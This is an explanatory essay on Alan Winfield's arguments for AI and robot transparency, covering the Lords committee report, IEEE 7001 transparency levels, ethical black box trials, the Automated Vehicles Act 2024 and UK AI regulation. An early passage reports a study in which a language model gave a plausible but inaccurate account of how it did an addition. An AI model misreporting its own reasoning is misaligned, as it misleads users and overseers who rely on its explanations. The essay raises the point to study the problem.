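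Thousands of sensor readings would help the investigator, who has specialist tools and weeks to use them, but would baffle the robot's owner, who has no training and only a few seconds. The explanation "I stopped because you were in the doorway" would satisfy the owner, but an investigator would have to check that it was true.

A robot's explanation of its own behaviour may well be false. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. A care robot could give its owner an equally plausible and inaccurate account, so a system that explains itself well may still not be transparent in Winfield's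 sense.

Winfield wanted every driverless car, wherever its maker was based, to carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. He first said that the law should give accident investigators access to the data, then that the data should be "publicly accessible". Public access is a very different requirement, because the recordings would show where people had travelled, and investigators can do their job without publishing them.

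### Testing the hard line

In their evidence to the Lords, Robert Fisher, Alan Bundy and five colleagues at the University of Edinburgh agreed with Winfield that deep learning's decisions are "completely unintelligible", but drew a different conclusion. They would license critical AI systems that passed a set of standardised tests, "irrespective of the mechanism used by the AI component". Driving examiners similarly assess how a candidate drives without studying the candidate's brain.

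Serious failures are rare, so finding them takes a lot of testing. Human drivers in the American cities where the robotaxi company Waymo operates have about 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death, according to Waymo. If a new car had the same rate, the probability of its driving *m* million miles without such a crash would be e^(−0.21*m*), which falls to 5% at about 14 million miles. Testers would therefore need about 14 million miles without a serious crash to be 95% confident that the car was safer than a human driver, and they might have to start again after a major software update. Before granting a licence, regulators would have to rely on simulations and test tracks, which may leave out the situations in which the car would fail.

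Waymo's cars, which depend on deep learning, have since driven far enough to be compared with human drivers. By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 180 instead of 1,020. It puts the reduction in crashes causing serious injury or death at 95%. Waymo chose the method, raising the human injury rate to allow for crashes that drivers never report to the police and leaving out freeways. But it has to file the crash reports with the American road safety regulator, and other researchers can check the calculation.

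Independent evidence mostly agrees. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than among human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, however, Waymo's crash rate was higher than human drivers'.

If American regulators had applied Winfield's rule strictly and kept deep learning off the roads, people would probably have driven most of those miles, and there would have been hundreds more crashes with injuries. This is strong evidence against a general ban on opaque systems in cars, but it does not weaken the case for investigation, because about 180 crashes still need explaining.

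Investigators can also learn a good deal about a crash without reading the network's weights. Chris Reed, a professor of law at Queen Mary University of London, described to the Lords what he called ex post transparency, in which people discover how a system decides by testing it in the same circumstances. With a flight-recorder log and a copy of the software, an investigator could replay a crash, remove the cyclist's luggage from the scene and see whether the car now brakes. Several such trials could show which details mattered. Investigators can therefore sometimes find the cause, as Winfield wanted, without the ban he thought necessary.

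His claim that nobody can understand a decision from a network's internal structure is also out of date. In the 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found internal features representing Texas that led it to answer Austin. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered Sacramento.

However, the researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they studied a language model, not the software in a car. "Impossible" was too strong, but an accident investigator could not rely on this method to get an answer.

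The hard line is most persuasive where outcomes are hard to measure. Crashes and miles driven are easy to count, but a bank that refuses a mortgage never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it, so testing the system by its outcomes misses the people it wrongly turned away. In such cases, the reasons for a decision may be the only thing anyone can check.

### What the Lords adopted

The committee published its report on 16 April 2018. On transparency it came close to Winfield's position:

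- **Paragraph 99.** Full technical transparency may be impossible for some systems and is often unhelpful. In particular safety-critical situations it is imperative, and regulators must have the power to require more transparent forms of AI, "even at the potential expense of power and accuracy".
- **Paragraph 105.** Nobody should deploy an AI system that could substantially affect a person's life unless it can give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. For deep neural networks this may mean delay.
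- **Paragraph 106.** The new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation should produce guidance on intelligible AI, in consultation with the IEEE, the British Standards Institution and others, and developers should agree standards for their own sectors.

Paragraph 99 accepts the risk that a more transparent system will make more mistakes, which Winfield had not discussed. Paragraph 105 is at least as strict as his hard line, and Waymo's record is equally strong evidence against it, since a car can affect someone's life. Paragraph 105 also relies on the system's own explanation, which may not be accurate.

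The committee gives Winfield little credit in these passages. In paragraph 95 it says that access to source code will not necessarily reveal why a system made a particular decision, and footnote 120 attributes the point to him at Q22. In the transcript it was Karachalios who talked about source code, so the footnote appears to be a mistake. The mix-up matters a little, because the two men meant different things by transparency. The committee defined technical transparency as experts understanding how a system is put together, which is close to Karachalios's meaning. Publishing a neural network's code would satisfy that definition, but a crash investigator would not learn much from it. Yet in paragraph 99 the committee calls for different forms of AI, which makes sense only if transparency means being able to find out why a system made a decision, as Winfield meant.

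In paragraph 104 the committee contrasted the owner of a self-driving car, who asks why it chose a route, with an accident investigator, who needs much finer detail about a crash. This resembles Winfield's pair of examples, but the committee cited nobody for it. It may have taken the idea from him, though IBM, Reed and others had also told it that different people need different information. Many witnesses had also suggested restricting unintelligible systems in important or safety-critical uses, so the idea in paragraph 99 was not his alone. The committee cited a law firm, Bristows, rather than Winfield for the argument that strict regulation makes people trust aviation. Unlike the Commons committee, however, the Lords mentioned BS 8611 and the IEEE's ethical standards, on which Winfield had spent much of his time.

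The committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators should deal with AI in their own sectors. Winfield had not asked for blanket regulation. The committee complained that few witnesses had made clear which specific rules it should consider, but Winfield had suggested at least two: compulsory standards for safety-critical systems, and data recorders for driverless cars.

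The committee also decided against a new regulator. Some witnesses, including the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had wanted one, while the Open Rights Group feared it would overlap with existing regulators. Clement-Jones confirmed the decision in an AI Business interview published the same day as the report, *We Don't Think A Special AI Regulator Is The Way Forward*. Relying on existing bodies was compatible with Winfield's idea of several watchdogs for different fields, provided each field had one. The committee asked the Government Office for AI and the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to look for gaps, and wanted the National Audit Office's advice on whether regulators had enough money for the extra work.

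The UK government replied to the Lords report on 28 June 2018 in *AI in the UK* (2018). The House of Lords debated the report on 19 November, when Clement-Jones praised the committee's "high degree of unanimity" (Hansard, *Monday 19th November 2018*, 2018).

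## Standards, accident investigation and an AI regulator in Britain, 2018 to 2026

When Winfield spoke to the Lords in 2017, his IEEE working group, P7001, was still drafting its transparency standard. The group completed the *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* in December 2021 (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022), and IEEE published it the following March as IEEE 7001-2021 (IEEE, 2022).

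### Measuring transparency

The working group had to make transparency something an assessor could check, and *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains how the draft standard did this. The paper defines transparency as passing on honest information about the causes of a system's behaviour, in a form the recipient can understand. Because different people need different information, the draft has a separate scale for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale starts at 0, for no transparency, and can go up to 5.

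The table below sets out the investigators' scale for robots, including driverless cars. The example in the last column is a car that has hit a cyclist.

| Level | What the 2021 draft requires | What investigators could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A device that records the robot's surroundings | Where the cyclist was and how the car moved |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and the robot's movements | Whether the sensors detected something, and when the brakes came on |
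| 3 | A log in a standard format that also records high-level decisions | That the car decided to carry on |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | That it had classified the cyclist as a plastic bag |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | The same facts, in a form that is quicker to interpret |

If the brakes failed, level 2 would probably be enough to find the cause. If the brakes worked but the software did not use them, investigators would need level 3 or 4. Even then, the log would not show why a neural network misclassified a cyclist as a bag. Winfield and colleagues acknowledged that deep neural networks were hard to explain, but they wrote the standard to cover machine learning as well as conventional software. IEEE 7001 is much less strict than the position Winfield took with the Lords, because an opaque system may get a low mark but its maker can still sell it.

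The standard uses a different scale for the car's passengers. Level 1 is a user manual, and level 2 is an interactive version of it. At level 3 a passenger can ask the car why it just did something, and at level 4 what it would do in a hypothetical situation. The standard requires the answers to be honest. An assessor can easily check that a car answers questions, but would need the investigators' log to check that its answers are honest.

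A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one of the five groups, so a user manual would be enough. Winfield and colleagues warned that it would be misleading to call a product compliant without giving its level for each group. The standard leaves the choice of level to an ethical risk assessment. In one of their worked examples, an imaginary company designing a vacuum cleaner for hospitals chooses level 3 for investigators and rejects levels 4 and 5 because the machine has few behaviours and does not learn. That is reasonable for a vacuum cleaner, but a company that picks its own level has an incentive to pick one that is cheap to meet, so a regulator would have to set the minimum for safety-critical products.

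With that addition, IEEE 7001 could support a legal requirement, unlike BS 8611 in its 2016 form. The British Standards Institution (BSI) issued a new edition of BS 8611 in March 2023, but it is still a guide. According to BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023), the main changes help users to identify ethical risks.

Neither BS 8611 nor IEEE 7001 is binding, although a voluntary standard can still influence practice. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, give the example of BS 7671, the British standard for electrical wiring, which is the most widely accepted way for electricians to show that they have complied with the law. BS 8611 and IEEE 7001 have no comparable status, and there is little evidence that manufacturers use them. The two worked examples for IEEE 7001, the vacuum cleaner and the RoboTED teddy bear,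 are fictional, so they show how the standard can be applied but not whether manufacturers have adopted it.

### The ethical black box

Investigators cannot get beyond level 1 without a data log. In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), Winfield and Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. In 2019, Winfield argued in UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* that the law should require such a recorder in all robots and some AIs.

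*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a first draft of a specification for a data recorder in robots that interact with people. The recorder stores data from the robot's sensors, motors and decision-making software, with the date and time. It sends nothing back to the robot, so it cannot affect what the robot does. When the memory is full, new records replace the oldest. In *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box*, Winfield (2022) called the draft incomplete because it covered only the data and their format, and he asked for comments.

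The draft has a serious weakness as a basis for law because almost everything an investigator would want is optional. Each operating record must include the time and a checksum, a number used to detect corrupted data. Sensor readings, motor positions, camera images and the robot's decisions are all optional, so a manufacturer could comply with a recorder that logged little more than the time. This flexibility is reasonable because a robot without a camera cannot store images. In *Robot Accident Investigation*, Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020) expected that cars, healthcare robots and toys would each need their own standard. Whoever writes those standards will have to decide which data are compulsory. They will also have to deal with privacy, because the draft allows for sound clips and camera images, which a care robot would record inside its owner's home.

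Winfield and his colleagues tested the recorder in staged accidents. These were part of RoboTIPS, a research project that Marina Jirotka led from March 2019 to February 2024 with Winfield as co-investigator, according to RoboTIPS's *Project information*. In the scenario for a pilot in April 2022, a neighbour found an elderly man injured on his kitchen floor while his care robot, which should have called for help, wandered about. Volunteers played the victim and the witnesses, and two investigators who knew nothing of the scenario interviewed them and examined the robot's log. Winfield reported that the investigators correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident, but he withheld the details so that he could repeat the exercise with other people.

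*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of a staged accident in February 2024. A warehouse worker called Paul wore an exoskeleton, a powered frame that helped his arms lift. He got into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who fell and hurt his back. Paul ignored his manager's advice to take a break and went on lifting boxes unsupervised. The exoskeleton then lost power and stiffened, and a box fell on his face.

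The recorder took 12 readings once a second, but a fault on the day meant that it missed the signals from Paul's arm muscles. The investigators were still confident about the second accident, because every reading fell to zero when Paul was hurt. They could not tell whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which counted in Paul's favour, but the muscle signals were missing. A shove can also take less than a second, so the recorder might have missed one even if all its sensors had worked. The investigators' recommendations included a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton freezing under load and an alarm to warn the wearer if the muscle sensors failed.

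The exercise supports Winfield's claim that investigators need good data, since they were least certain where the log had a gap. But the test was easy in one respect, because the organisers had deliberately cut the power, which is obvious in a log. Nobody had to work out why a neural network had made a bad decision, the problem that worried Winfield most in 2016 and 2017. A harder trial would use a robot whose learned software had made a harmful choice.

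### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

In 2016, Winfield asked who would investigate driverless car crashes. Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, this is now the job of inspectors of automated vehicle incidents, whom the Secretary of State must appoint. Their purpose is to understand and reduce the risks of these vehicles, not to establish blame or liability. They can demand information, search premises and seize equipment, usually with a warrant. They can also require the police to let them interview a witness first. Anyone who obstructs them can go to prison for up to two years.

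In his article on driverless cars, Winfield had imagined how an investigation branch would respond to a fatal crash. The Act's provisions for investigation closely match his account, but inspectors have less power over what happens after an investigation than he imagined.

| Winfield's imaginary branch, 2016 | The Act |
|---|---|
| Independent investigators | Civil servants, on terms that the Secretary of State decides |
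| Read the car's log, which is in a standard format | Can demand data, but the Act sets no format |
| Explain the cause in public within days | Report to the Secretary of State, who may make rules on deadlines and publication |
| Order a recall and approve the repair | Have no such power, but the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw a vehicle's authorisation |

The inspectors have no power to withdraw a car, which avoids the conflict of interest in Winfield's version but does not make them fully independent. The Secretary of State authorises the vehicles, appoints the inspectors and receives their reports, so an inspector may have to tell a minister that the minister's own department approved a dangerous car. Air accident investigators also belong to the Department for Transport, but a separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates the airlines. Winfield had asked whether driverless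 cars should also have a separate regulator, but the Act gives the job to the Secretary of State.

The Act lets ministers require companies to collect information and share it with public authorities or with private businesses such as insurers. It does not itself require a flight recorder. Any rule that makes companies share data must state the purpose, which protects privacy better than making the data publicly accessible, as Winfield suggested to the Lords.

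The Act also departs from Winfield's strict position on opaque systems. To be authorised, a car must be able to drive itself safely and legally, and ministers must write the safety principles so that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Because these requirements concern how the car drives, a car that relies on deep learning can meet them even if nobody can explain each decision. The Edinburgh researchers had proposed a similar approach to the Lords.

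None of this shows that Winfield influenced the Act. The Act came out of a long review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission. Britain also already had investigators for air, rail and marine accidents who could serve as a model.

The provisions closest to his proposals were also slow to take effect. On 12 June 2026, two years after the Act became law, the parts on authorisation, data-sharing by authorised companies and incident inspectors were still not in force. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the Department for Transport asked for evidence on the detailed rules, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*. The questions covered incident investigation, according to Gardner's *Beyond the green light* (2026).

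Ministers brought other parts of the Act into force first. Since January 2026 the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered its self-driving software. Most of a permit scheme for automated passenger services, with its own rules on sharing data, took effect on 15 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93*. Rules on how companies may market automated vehicles will follow on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime*.

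Because of this sequence, companies can obtain permits to carry passengers before the Act's inspectors have any powers. If one of their cars killed a cyclist in the meantime, the police would have to investigate, as in the first of the two outcomes Winfield imagined in 2016. The permit scheme's data rules might at least make the police less dependent on the manufacturer's cooperation.

Other robots are outside the Act. The Health and Safety Executive investigates accidents at work, and Winfield and Studley think its remit arguably covers care robots in hospitals and care homes. They argue that the same robot in a private home has no regulatory oversight, and that no agency would investigate if it hurt someone. Their claim about oversight goes too far, because British law requires consumer products to be safe wherever people use them. But they are right that there is a gap in investigation,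 since enforcing product safety law does not require anyone to find out exactly why a robot failed and publish the lessons.

### Advice without a regulator

Britain has not created the watchdog that Winfield asked the Lords for in 2017, although it has set up several public bodies for AI. The government established the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in 2018 to promote responsible uses of AI (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025, *From Turing to Tomorrow*). It was an advisory body, and ministers renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024. The AI Council, which Winfield had agreed could be the starting point for a watchdog, began work in 2019 as a committee of outside experts. It had no powers over companies, and the government closed it in 2023.

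Ministers had meanwhile decided to rely on existing regulators. The government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, for regulators to apply in their own fields. The principles had no legal force. Ministers argued that regulators who already know medicine or finance can judge the risks of AI in those fields better than a new body could. They also thought that a single AI regulator would cause confusion and conflict with existing ones.

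This is a good argument for a diagnostic tool or a driverless car, where most of the danger depends on how people use the product. Winfield had been unsure whether Britain needed one watchdog or several. But the government had admitted in its 2021 AI strategy that separate regulators might contradict each other or overlap. The approach is weakest for general-purpose models. A bank, a hospital and a toymaker may all use the same model. If it has a fault, three regulators might each discover it separately, and none might have clear authority to make the developer fix it.

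ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made this weakness more pressing. The government responded in 2023 by creating the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute tests advanced models and studies their risks, so it has some of the expertise a watchdog would need, but it depends on companies' cooperation and cannot stop them releasing a model.

The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to regulate the development of the most powerful models. On 10 January 2025 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published the government's response to its inquiry into AI governance, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). That month ministers also responded to an AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, presented as a chance for Britain to "shape the AI revolution". They promised to strengthen existing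 regulators. By July the law on powerful models had not appeared, according to Ritchie and colleagues, who recommended a flexible regulator for the development of the most advanced AI. Their regulator would cover less than Winfield's watchdog, which was also meant for care robots and cars.

In March 2026 a member of the Lords asked the government how it had assessed the use of AI in robots and machinery, and whether it planned to regulate that use. In her reply, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Baroness Lloyd of Effra described the technology as a driver of productivity and cited £52 million for Robotics Adoption Hubs, which will help businesses use it. She repeated the government's commitment to improve regulators' capabilities and said it would legislate where there was evidence of "any serious gaps". She announced no new framework for robots and did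 not mention standards or accident investigation.

Legislating on evidence is sensible, but it requires someone to collect that evidence, as Winfield had argued the year before. On the blog where he published *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't* (2025), he welcomed the strong support for regulation backed by standards at a conference on safe and ethical AI, held in Paris in February 2025. He was especially pleased that the conference's call to action included mandatory incident reporting, for which he had lobbied. In a talk that June, he said that the public AI Incident Database, which relies on cases reported in the press, almost certainly captures only "the tip of the iceberg". Compulsory reporting would show ministers more clearly where the serious gaps are, including in private homes, where an accident with a care robot may never make the news.
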